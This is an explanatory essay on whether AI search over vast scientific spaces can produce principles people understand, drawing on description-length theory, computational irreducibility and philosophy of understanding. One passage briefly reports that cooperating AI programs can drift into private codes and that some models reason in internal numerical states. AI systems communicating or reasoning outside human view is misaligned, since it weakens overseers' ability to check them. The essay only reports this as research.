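# Can AI turn intractable search spaces into scientific principles that people understand?

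## What the dispute is about

Scientific superintelligence means an AI system that would carry out every step of the scientific method better than people do. Some companies and researchers expect such systems, and the more hopeful among them think a machine could search through more possibilities than any human team could and produce short principles that people can learn, test and build on. Other researchers accept that machines will make discoveries but doubt that people will always be able to learn from them, and fear that science will fill with answers that work but that nobody can explain.

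The dispute became less hypothetical during 2026. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected research problems that physicists had solved but never published, each about a day's work for someone at the top of the field. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that leading models solved about 60% of them in preliminary results from September, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of the finished set. Because these problems already had answers, the figures measure skill at solving, but not how much a physicist would learn from a machine's solution to a problem that no one had been able to solve.

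### The aim, and what it leaves out

The definition of scientific superintelligence comes from Lila Sciences, a company that builds laboratories in which AI systems propose, design and analyse experiments. Lila's chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, told Brodsky in *The scientific sprint*, an article published by IBM, that a system would qualify if it could do science "beyond human intelligence at every step of the process".

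Lila Sciences' *Scaling autonomous science to build scientific superintelligence* presents this as the company's mission and plans to pursue it by running automated experiments on a large scale and training the next generation of models on the results. The company's short post *Scientific Superintelligence* (2026) goes further and likens the present moment in science to 1997 in chess, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it offers no measurement to support the comparison. Von Maltzahn told Brodsky that Lila's platform took four months to find new catalysts for making hydrogen, free of platinum-group metals, where experts had expected the work to take a decade. This is the company's own account, and a catalyst is useful whether or not anyone knows why it works.

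Lila's definition compares machines with people but leaves out what people would come to know. Describing that requires a second term, epistemic reach, which is the range of questions that a person or community can answer with reasons they can check. A machine might outperform every living scientist while human epistemic reach stayed roughly the same.

### Spaces too large to examine

A search space is the set of all candidate answers to a question, such as formulas, molecules, experiments or proofs. The space is intractable when nobody could examine them all one by one.

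A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. If we simplify by assuming that each amino acid can take only three positions, a chain of 100 has 3<sup>100</sup> possible shapes, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. A computer that checked a trillion shapes every second would need more than 10<sup>28</sup> years to check them all, roughly a billion billion times the age of the universe, and each amino acid added to the chain would triple that time.

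Yet many real proteins fold within seconds, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts folded shapes from the sequence of amino acids. Neither the protein nor the program tries every possible shape. A search can therefore find an answer quickly even in an intractable space, if the candidates differ in some regular way that the search can exploit.

### What a machine may return

A search can end in a single answer, such as a molecule or an instrument design. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine a program that discovers the best material yet for storing energy. The material might transform the battery industry, but by the paper's definition, chemists would gain understanding from it only if they could use the underlying idea in other settings without a computer.

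A machine may instead return a predictor, which answers a whole family of questions. Krenn and colleagues placed AlphaFold here and called it an oracle: its predictions would change biochemistry, but it did not directly tell anyone how proteins fold. (Whether such a system has nonetheless absorbed some of the physics is a question for experiment.)

The hopeful argument instead requires a principle or a mechanism. A principle is a short general statement from which people can derive many particular outcomes. A mechanism is an account of the parts and causes that produce an outcome, which people can use to work out what would happen if one of them changed. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who in the nineteenth century replaced separate laws of electricity and magnetism with four short equations. The equations also implied electromagnetic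 waves that nobody had yet detected, and these later became the basis of radio. According to Asimov Press, a computer system trained only on the measurements might have predicted them all perfectly without ever discovering radio.

That thought experiment is open to dispute. A good enough predictor might have forecast the waves correctly if someone had thought to ask about them, but a person with the equations could see that there was something to ask. A single tested answer settles one question. A predictor settles many, though the reason to trust it is its record of success. A principle also leads people to questions nobody had asked, and lets them follow the reasoning to the answer.

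### What counts as understanding

Krenn and colleagues take their standard for scientific understanding from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt, who developed it with Dennis Dieks in 2005 and expanded it in a 2017 book. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* gives the standard's two parts in de Regt's wording. Scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. A theory T is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations".

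For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving particles can see without an equation that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster particles strike the walls harder and more often. Someone who has only a table of pressures and temperatures can look up the same result, but would not know what to expect in a case the table does not cover.

Two features of the criterion matter for machine-made science. First, intelligibility depends on people's skills, so a theory that baffles physicists today may become intelligible to them after some years of training. Second, the criterion does not require a theory to be true. *Technological Understanding* describes a more demanding view, typical among philosophers, that understanding requires a true explanation the scientist can grasp. De Regt requires only that the explanation fit the evidence and be consistent. Krenn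 and colleagues leave aside the question of truth, and mention an argument that even false theories can produce genuine understanding.

With this standard in hand, and after surveying dozens of scientists about how computers had helped them to new ideas, Krenn and colleagues distinguish three roles for AI:

- An instrument, or "computational microscope", shows people what they cannot observe directly. Simulations of the coronavirus spike protein, for example, revealed new functions of the sugar molecules attached to it, and changed how researchers thought about such sugars in general.
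- A source of inspiration produces something surprising that people then explain. Calculations on ammonia under high pressure turned up a stable crystal in which layers of NH<sub>2</sub> alternate with layers of NH<sub>4</sub>, where a dense phase of ordinary NH<sub>3</sub> might have seemed likelier. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry, and chemists can now apply the idea at high pressure without running a simulation.
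- An agent of understanding does the generalising itself and carries the concept over to new phenomena.

In the first two roles, a person takes the last step, from result to principle. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues found no example of the third role in the literature or among the scientists they asked, but the systems have changed a great deal since. They also proposed a test for it. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions teacher and student separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations across various contexts, the teacher has understood the theory. The test makes machine understanding depend on human understanding, because a machine that cannot teach a human cannot pass. Krenn and colleagues were confident that a machine with real understanding should always be able to pass it on, however far it had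 advanced beyond current human knowledge.

### The hopeful argument

Put in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many scientific questions have search spaces that people cannot examine, and human intuition has so far explored only a small part of them.
2. AI systems can propose and test candidates far faster than people can, and so will reach parts of these spaces where nobody has looked.
3. Among the things they find there will be true principles and mechanisms, short enough to state and to test.
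4. People can learn these principles, check them and derive further results from them.
5. People will therefore be able to answer, with reasons they can check, questions that they could not have answered alone. Their epistemic reach will grow.

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) set out the first two steps in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. Their examples of large search spaces are families of gravitational theories, competing accounts of the early universe and the combinations in which genes interact. The roughly 20,000 human genes can form some 200 million pairs and more than a trillion triples. Intuition has guided scientists to promising parts of these spaces with remarkable success, but most of the possibilities remain unexplored. Jimenez and colleagues argue that groups of cooperating AI agents, some proposing models and others criticising them or testing them against data,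 could extend the reach of science as well as speed it up.

Their main example is Denario, a system of this kind that several of them helped build. In one demonstration, researchers asked it to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of "ghosts", unstable components that would ruin the theory. Denario identified the symmetries on its own. A symmetry is the sort of short, reusable statement that step 3 requires. But this is one controlled case, and one of Denario's builders took part in it.

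Jimenez and colleagues claim much less about steps 3 and 4. They write that AI scientists in the full sense do not exist yet, and that current models on their own do not reliably refute wrong ideas or extrapolate beyond what they have learned. In their view, translating machine discoveries into a vocabulary that scientists can recognise and understand is still an unmet challenge. They argue for the search but do not argue that its results will be short.

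Not everyone thinks AI needs to produce principles that people understand. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, writes that a new generation of drugs has come from brute-force analysis of huge datasets, without an elegant hypothesis at the start, and expects future therapies to come the same way. The article is an opinion column based on a week of conversations in the biotechnology industry. If he is right, medicine could improve a great deal even if steps 3 and 4 failed.

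### The worry

Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen and the 2022 paper's first author, expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He finds this unacceptable because the whole goal of physics is to understand things from first principles, and he calls the prospect the "dystopia of future science". His view appears in *The Prediction Revolution: AI and the Future of Science*, a book by the AI reporter Grace Huckins with a publication date of 3 December 2026, which *MIT Technology Review* excerpted on 30 November. Huckins told Stanford (2025) that she was trying to reflect in the book that AI brings potential and risk in equal measure.

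The worry comes partly from experience in Krenn's own laboratory. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes AI programs that design physics experiments. In 2017 one of these programs led to a new way of entangling photons, and people came to understand how it worked. A later project produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors, all more sensitive in theory than the designs that hundreds of researchers had developed over decades. Krenn and his collaborators could confirm by calculation that the new detectors should work, but after half a year of analysis they still could not see the general idea behind them, so by de Regt's criterion they did not understand the designs.

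Krenn told Huckins that new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage. He and Champion propose an AI teacher that would explain a discovery, answer questions, set exercises and track what the student had grasped, though they had seen no practical effort to build one for science. But the confidence of 2022 has weakened, and Krenn and Champion now call it uncertain whether people will ever fully understand such solutions the way a superhumanly intelligent system does.

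### Where the argument can fail

The hopeful argument can break down at four points.

There may be no short principle to find. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that for some questions, the only way to find the outcome, with or without AI, is to simulate the system step by step. A faster machine would finish the simulation sooner, but it would not produce an explanation shorter than the simulation itself.

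Even if a short principle exists, the search may not find it. Brodsky reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told readers to expect "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf's reason is that a real breakthrough contradicts most of what a system has learned from, as Copernicus contradicted the astronomy of his day. Krenn and Champion raise the related possibility that the design of artificial scientists could leave whole regions of a search space unexplored without anyone noticing.

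The search may find a principle that people cannot grasp. The detector designs show what this might be like for researchers, but half a year of failing to understand the designs does not prove that nobody ever will, or even that a single principle underlies them.

Finally, the principle may be short and clear but still false. Jimenez and colleagues warn that machines can already produce plausible manuscripts faster than people can evaluate them, and that errors that enter the literature may become training data for later models. A scientist can easily understand a wrong theory and draw consequences from it, and may keep doing so until an experiment contradicts it.

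## When a large space has a short description

Step 3 of the hopeful argument assumes that a vast search space contains principles short enough to state. "Short" has had an exact mathematical meaning since the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the regularity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces them. On this view, a law of nature compresses a long list of facts into a shorter description from which someone can recover the list. The theory explains why such descriptions are useful and proves that most lists have no shorter description.

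### Laws as compressions

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin and almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. A code that exploits this imbalance can shrink it to about 72% of its length at best.

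Scientific measurements usually look like that last sequence, with a pattern and some noise. Minimum description length, a rule that the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, counts the cost of both. Given data D, it prefers the hypothesis H with the smallest value of

L(H) + L(D|H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the hypothesis, which in practice means listing the errors the hypothesis makes. Anyone with both parts can reconstruct every measurement exactly.

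### A thousand falls

Grünwald mentions a table of falling objects as an example, and the numbers here are invented to show where the saving comes from. An experimenter drops a ball 1,000 times and measures how far it has fallen after various times of up to two seconds. The reader already knows the times and needs only the distances. Each distance is at most 20 metres, measured to the nearest millimetre, so it is one of about 20,000 possible values and takes 14.3 bits. All 1,000 distances take 14,288 bits.

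Suppose 1,000 measurements scatter around the law d = ½gt² with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. Mao and Zou (2026), in *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge*, give the usual number of bits needed to record n such errors as (n/2) log<sub>2</sub>(2πeσ²/δ²), where σ is the standard deviation and δ the precision of the record. If δ is 1 millimetre, the errors take 5,369 bits. The law itself needs far fewer bits. We can allow 20 bits for each number in a formula, which is enough for six digits, and 40 bits for the formula's form.

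| Description | Hypothesis, L(H) | Errors, L(D\|H) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table as it stands | 0 | 14,288 | 14,288 |
| Best straight line | 80 | 12,561 | 12,641 |
| d = ½gt² | 60 | 5,369 | 5,429 |
| Polynomial of degree 20 | 460 | 5,355 | 5,815 |
| Polynomial of degree 999 | 20,040 | 0 | 20,040 |

The straight line is short but fits badly. The polynomial of degree 20 fits a little better than the true law because its extra coefficients let it follow some of the random errors. Each extra coefficient removes about 0.7 bits of error on average but takes 20 bits to write down. Grünwald describes a more compact code in which the bits per coefficient grow only as ½ log<sub>2</sub> n. That is 5 bits here, which is still more than the coefficient saves. A polynomial of degree 999 can pass through every point, but its description is longer than the table it was supposed to compress.

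Most of the 5,429 bits describe the measuring instrument's errors. If those errors were 1 millimetre instead of 1 centimetre, describing them would take only 2,047 bits, while the law would still take 60.

### Why a shorter description tends to predict better

There are few short hypotheses, so a good fit by one of them is unlikely to be luck. Fewer than 2<sup>61</sup> hypotheses fit into 60 bits. If one of them would be wrong by more than 5 centimetres in at least 5% of falls, its chance of getting through 1,000 independent trials without such an error is at most 0.95<sup>1000</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. Multiplying this by 2<sup>61</sup> gives an upper bound of roughly 1 in 8,000 on the chance that even one hypothesis this short and this inaccurate would pass every trial. The same calculation gives no assurance for hypotheses of 460 bits, because there are so many of them that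 some bad ones could easily pass.

The argument assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. It covers another two-second fall, but not a ten-second fall, because air resistance would have changed the motion by then.

Large neural networks seem to be an exception, because they can have more adjustable weights than training examples and still predict well. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure these networks' description length differently, using a sender and a receiver that start with the same untrained network and the same images. The sender transmits the images' labels in batches, encoding them with the network's current predictions, so a well-predicted label takes few bits. After each batch, both sides train on everything sent so far, so the receiver ends up with the trained network without being sent its weights.

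The receiver would not have needed some of those bits if it had started with the finished network. Yang and colleagues prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the number of these extra bits is on average an upper limit on the network's description length. On two standard collections of labelled photographs, this number also had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. A network with millions of weights may therefore have a fairly short description, though not one that anybody could read as a formula. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether this kind of reasoning applies to such networks.

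Solomonoff used a prior, meaning a degree of belief held before seeing any data, that favors strings with short descriptions. If a general-purpose computer runs random coin tosses as its program, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, so the computer is much more likely to print strings that have short programs. The prior for a string x is m(x), the probability that the computer prints x. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives the theorem that connects m(x) with complexity: K(x) = −log<sub>2</sub> m(x), apart from a constant that does not depend on x.

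Anyone who adopts Solomonoff's prior believes that the world is probably simple. Grünwald rejects that belief as a justification for minimum description length. He treats the preference for simple hypotheses as a strategy that works well on small samples, even when the process behind the data is extremely complicated. In his view, the success of short hypotheses elsewhere is no reason to expect the next unsolved problem to have a short answer.

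### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. For general-purpose programming languages, this effect is limited because a program in one language can run in another if a translator is added. The translator's length is fixed, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most that amount, however large the dataset. But for a table of 1,000 numbers, the translator may be longer than any of the laws being compared.

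The bit counts mean something only if the language was chosen before the data were collected. Otherwise, someone could easily cheat by inventing a language in which the single symbol "1" stands for the whole table.

Even an honest choice of functions can leave out the one that describes the data. Grünwald takes data that follow the exponential function e<sup>x</sup> and gives the learner only polynomials. As measurements accumulate, the rule selects polynomials of higher and higher degree. These predict well within the measured range, but the rule never settles on a final formula. Anyone with a symbol for the exponential could write the law in a few characters.

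A neural network's design also acts as a language, because it favours some patterns over others when several fit the data. This preference is called inductive bias. Wolfram trained small networks on part of a sine wave, the curve that describes a weight moving on a spring. They reproduced that part but failed to continue it correctly, and how they went wrong depended on the mathematical function their units used. As he says, training on whole families of waves would have fixed this, but only by supplying the missing pattern in advance.

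### Most strings have no short description

There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits. Fewer than 2<sup>n−9</sup> possible descriptions are at least 10 bits shorter, and each can stand for only one string. So fewer than 1 string in 512 can be shortened by 10 bits or more, and fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. No algorithm can improve on these limits, because they follow from counting alone.

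Using the law to describe the table of falls saved 8,859 bits. By the same arithmetic, any code fixed in advance could save at least that many bits on fewer than 1 in 2<sup>8858</sup> of all possible tables of that size, so the saving is not a coincidence (2<sup>8858</sup> has more than 2,600 digits).

A short description can also exist but take too much computation to find. For example, some generators of seemingly random numbers work by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the encryption program and the key are enough to reproduce it. Yet Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that an observer without the key, and with a realistic limit on computing time, can barely compress the output of a secure generator. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, which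 cryptographers generally accept but have not proved. If nature contained a process like this, an AI system could miss a law a few lines long, however much data it had.

### Nobody can certify the shortest law

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, which means that no program can take any string and return the length of its shortest description. If such a program existed, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program might be a few thousand bits long, but by definition no program under a million bits can print that string.

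Chaitin proved a related limit. Every formal system of proof has a threshold L, and no proof in the system can show that a particular string has complexity above L, although nearly all long strings do. Finzi and colleagues put L at typically no more than a few thousand bits.

An automated scientist that finds a shorter law than the accepted one has proved that the accepted law was not the shortest. Beyond the threshold, however, it can never prove that its own law is the shortest. K(D) is a lower bound on the length of every two-part description, as *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* sets out, but nobody can determine in general how far a given theory is above that bound.

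Practitioners avoid the problem by using a weaker language. If the only candidates are polynomials up to degree 20, with coefficients of fixed precision, a computer can in principle find the best one and prove that it is the best. Grünwald points out that some regular data will then look like noise. Even within such a restricted language, finding a good formula is hard in practice.

### Processes with no shortcut

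People can know a law and still be unable to foresee what will happen. Wolfram's standard example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together at every step according to a fixed rule. In his Rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour was 1 and both the cell and its right neighbour were 0, or if its left neighbour was 0 and at least one of the other two was 1. Otherwise it becomes 0.

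A simple rule can generate rows of 0s and 1s by setting each cell according to the three nearest cells in the row above. Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, one such rule produces 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step, and much of its interior soon looks random. The rule takes only 8 bits to state, one for each combination of three cells, so the pattern has a very short description. But there is no known way to find the middle cell of the millionth row much faster than by working through the rows above it.

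Wolfram calls such a process computationally irreducible. He argues that everything that happens in nature is a computation, and that a person or an AI predicting it must also compute. Under his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the predictor's computations are at most as sophisticated as the system's own, so the predictor cannot systematically find the outcome in fewer steps. But every irreducible system, he says, contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that someone can work out with little effort. Science has always worked within these pockets. In his view, AI can help to find more of them but cannot reduce the rest, and the pockets may not include what people want to know.

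The principle is a conjecture, and proofs for particular systems are rare, but experiments are consistent with it. Wolfram trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of an automaton's behaviour. It continued the simple stretches correctly but got the complicated ones only vaguely right. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, which mixes order with disorder, they kept improving as the researchers added computing power.

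These failures do not prove that no shortcut exists, since a different network might find one. When Finzi and colleagues asked for only eight steps of rule 30, a model learned to predict them about as well as is theoretically possible. They also showed how a network of that type can carry out the rule internally. An AI system that writes and runs its own programs could easily simulate all 48 steps, but it would be doing the work that Wolfram says nobody can avoid.

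### Asking coarser questions

Physicists rarely want to know the state of every cell in a cellular automaton. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to find, for each of the 256 elementary cellular automata, a simpler automaton that would reproduce its large-scale behaviour. They grouped cells into blocks, assigned each block a single value, and looked for a rule that predicted the blocks without using the details inside them.

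Grouping cells into blocks worked for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces seemingly random patterns. But if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, in which a 1 survives only between two other 1s. So a person can predict how large patches of 1s will shrink from the edges without tracking the cells elsewhere.

Some of the 240 successes are trivial, however. Rule 110 was, to Israeli and Goldenfeld's knowledge, the only one of the 256 rules that anyone had proved irreducible, and the predictable description they found for it amounts to the fact that the sequence 01010 never appears after the start. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, and they could not tell whether the obstacle was their limited computing power or something deeper. Their result shows that irreducible systems can be predictable in some respects, and Wolfram does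 not claim otherwise. How often the predictable aspects are the interesting ones remains an open question.

In physics, large spaces often have short descriptions. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10<sup>25</sup> air molecules in an office. After a few collisions nobody can predict the path of any one of them, yet the pressure and temperature of the room obey simple laws.

The coarse description may even be longer than the shortest one and still be more useful. In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton with simple rules, certain shapes travel across the grid and collide in regular ways. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer with unlimited computing power would need only the rules, whereas a limited observer does better by also learning how the shapes behave. They therefore modify minimum description length to consider only programs that finish within a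 set time. The length of the selected program, which they call epiplexity, measures how much structure an observer with that much time can learn. By this measure, their models learned almost no structure from the cellular automaton rule 30 and a great deal from rule 54. Similarly, a chemist's knowledge of acids would be redundant for someone who could solve the quantum mechanics of every molecule, but nobody can do that.

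### Physics and cells

The counting argument concerns strings picked at random, which nature's data are not. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that the functions scientists care about often need exponentially fewer parameters than arbitrary ones, because of properties common in physics. These include locality, which means that things are directly affected only by their surroundings, and symmetry, which here means that the same rule holds everywhere.

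A row of 100 cells shows how much these properties shorten the description. If the next state of a cell could depend on all 100 cells in any way, its rule would be a table with 2<sup>100</sup> entries. If only the cell and its two neighbours matter, the table has 8 entries, and the rules for the whole row take 800 bits. If every cell also follows the same rule, 8 bits are enough.

Lin and colleagues add compositionality, the building of complicated things from simpler parts. They prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2<sup>n</sup> units to multiply n numbers, or more than a million units for 20 numbers. A deeper network can multiply the 20 numbers in pairs, which takes only 19 multiplications. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on deep learning, likewise argues that networks succeed by finding and exploiting locality and compositionality.

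This answers the counting argument well, but it does not answer Wolfram. Rule 30 is local and symmetric, yet it is unpredictable. Prediction in physics also depends on the separation of scales, which allows the temperature of a room to follow its own laws whatever the individual molecules do.

The case is weaker in cell biology. The field has some superb compressions, such as the genetic code, a table of 64 entries that translates genes into chains of amino acids and is shared, with small variations, by all known life. But evolution assembled the interactions among genes piecemeal, and no symmetry requires the 200 million possible pairs of human genes to obey one rule. If every pair interacted with its own unrelated strength, the shortest description would be the list of strengths. Genes work together in shared pathways, so the real description is surely shorter, but we don't know by how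 much. The separation of scales is also less dependable, since changing one letter of DNA can cause sickle-cell disease, whereas moving one air molecule doesn't affect the temperature of a room.

Mao and Zou made a small measurement of how much scientific relations compress data. Their automated system had accepted 252 relations from public datasets because they predicted new data well enough. For each relation, they divided the bits needed to describe the data without it by the bits needed with it. The relation between Mercury's speed and its distance from the Sun scored 4.62, and a formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen scored 3.04. A learned predictor of protein structure scored only 1.004, although it accounted for 54% of the variation in new data. Overall, 86% of the relations compressed almost nothing.

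Part of this contrast comes from how Mao and Zou count bits. They record every quantity to a millionth of its standard deviation, which takes about 22 bits per value, so even a predictor that removed 90% of the variance would save less than 2 bits per value. They accept that a true law would score badly if the measurements were noisy. Their paper is a preprint about a single system, written with the help of an AI agent, and one modest predictor is not enough to settle whether proteins have a shorter description. The example does illustrate that a relation can be useful for prediction without being anything like a law.

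Wolfram is more hopeful about protein folding than his general argument might suggest. Biologists want a protein's overall shape, not the exact position of every atom. He suspects that neural networks have found previously unknown regularities in proteins, though in the examples he shows, their predictions are often less accurate for more complicated structures.

### Several short descriptions can fit

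Even an excellent compression may not describe the true mechanism. Grünwald reports an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two formulas that relate the physical strength of a stimulus, such as light, to how strong it feels. Fechner's formula uses a logarithm and Stevens' a power, and each has two adjustable numbers. The researchers generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula, with random errors, and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens' formula still fitted better in 67% of the trials, because it is flexible enough to fit more patterns. Refined versions of minimum description length penalise that flexibility, which removes this particular bias, but they may still select the wrong formula from four noisy points.

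More data do not always help, because a system can have several correct descriptions. Israeli and Goldenfeld often found more than one way to simplify the same automaton, each capturing a different aspect of its behaviour.

Description length also doesn't reveal what causes what. For any two sets of data, describing the first and then using it to describe the second takes as many bits as doing so in the opposite order, apart from a small term. Describing a year of barometer readings and then the storms therefore takes about as many bits as describing the storms and then the readings. A machine could not learn from the total that pushing the needle down will not bring on a storm, and a mechanism has to account for the effects of such interventions. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) approaches causes by disturbing a system and observing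 how its complexity changes, and it explicitly disclaims the idea that complexity alone identifies causal truth.

The table of falls has the same weakness. In the law d = ½gt², the pull of gravity is constant, whereas in Newton's law of gravitation it grows slightly stronger as the ball approaches the centre of the Earth. Over a fall of two seconds the two laws differ by about a fiftieth of a millimetre, far too little for the experimenter to detect in any one fall. Newton's law needs an extra number, the Earth's radius, which adds 20 bits to the description. Over 1,000 falls, it shortens the description of the errors by only a tiny fraction of a bit, so minimum description length selects the less accurate law. The saving grows with the number of falls, but with this equipment the experimenter would need roughly a billion falls before it exceeded 20 bits. Data on something much farther away,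 such as the Moon, would justify the extra number with far fewer observations.

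## Whether a short description must be one people can understand

Minimum description length counts the bits in a hypothesis, but not the work a person must do to understand it. A hypothesis a few lines long can have consequences nobody foresees or use concepts nobody has learned. Step 4 of the hopeful argument, in which people learn the principles machines find, therefore needs its own defence. Most of the arguments for and against it are philosophical, and philosophical arguments can show that something is possible but not how often it happens.

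### Short rules with surprising consequences

The Ackermann function takes two whole numbers and returns a third. Three lines define it:

A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)

A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)) when m and n are both above 0

A(2, 2) is 7 and A(3, 3) is 61, but A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and nobody could write out A(5, 5) in full. Few readers would guess this from the definition, yet mathematicians understand the function well. When m is 1 it adds 2 to n, when m is 2 it roughly doubles n, when m is 3 it roughly raises 2 to the power n, and each further increase in m repeats the previous operation. Someone who knows this pattern can see how the function behaves without calculating its values. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter says they could probably compute A(5, 5) given endless time and paper, but that this would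 have little to do with understanding the result.

Computationally irreducible processes have no such pattern in their fine detail, but people can sometimes use them in explanations anyway. The philosopher Emily Sullivan discusses an example in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences alone, without institutional racism, could segregate neighbourhoods. He scattered two kinds of coin over a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square, repeating this until no coin needed to move. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule allowed coins to stay in mixed neighbourhoods.

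Nobody can predict where a particular coin will finish, especially if chance decides which coin moves next. The explanation doesn't depend on such predictions, because the segregated pattern appears whichever coins move. Schelling's model is therefore intelligible by de Regt's standard, but it wouldn't help someone predict which streets would change.

### Concepts that people have not learned

A formula can also be short because its symbols stand for a great deal. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes a theorem about knots that mathematicians found with the help of a neural network:

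|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) inj(K)<sup>−3</sup>

The inequality limits how much two numbers describing a knot K, one from algebra and one from geometry, can differ. It is shorter than most sentences, but readers can't understand it unless they know what the signature σ, the volume and the injectivity radius of a knot are. Even specialists had to learn one new term, the slope, because the researchers invented it during the project.

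A fair count of the bits would include those needed to define such terms. Suppose a machine states a law in 200 bits, using concepts that take 100,000 bits to define in words people already know (the numbers are invented). A newcomer then needs 100,200 bits to understand the law. But if a thousand laws of that length use the same concepts, the average falls to 300 bits per law. An unfamiliar vocabulary may therefore be worth years of study if it applies widely, and people have repeatedly put in those years. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) has a table of frameworks that transformed physics, including calculus, vector calculus and the mathematics of quantum theory. The table has a question mark where an example of a new framework from AI would go.

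Shalyt and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system will one day invent mathematics that it can share with other AI systems but cannot explain to people. They point out that cooperating programs in experiments can drift from natural language into codes suited to their task, and that some language models now reason in internal numerical states instead of words. These findings show that machines need not use human vocabulary, but people may still be able to translate their codes. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, suggested that aliens would probably have very different science and technology from ours, according to the host's summary. Similarly, people might have trouble recognising such a science at first but still be able to learn it.

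### Ideas that may be closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989) that people might be unable to understand some theories, however well a teacher explained them. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, but they cannot grasp the property of being an electron, as people can. Electrons are real even though monkeys cannot grasp what they are, and McGinn sees no reason to assume that people can grasp everything real.

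To show what closure would be like, he imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume believed human minds did. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom. It might notice that ice melts and want to know why, but it could never understand, because the explanation involves things it cannot perceive.

McGinn proposes that the human mind cannot understand the link between the brain and consciousness. He admits that a long history of failure to explain it is suggestive but hardly conclusive, and his example of John Locke shows why. Locke thought that humans would never understand the true science of matter, and McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong.

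Noah Smith applies a similar idea to AI in *A conversation with Claude*, a post on his blog Noahpinion. He writes that nature may contain stable, useful patterns too complex for anyone to hold in mind, as well as laws short enough for people to communicate and use. His example is language, which engineers taught machines to use without writing down simple laws for how it works. If materials science and biology contain patterns like this, Smith expects that AI will find them but will probably not be able to communicate them to people, just as a dog will never understand quantum mechanics.

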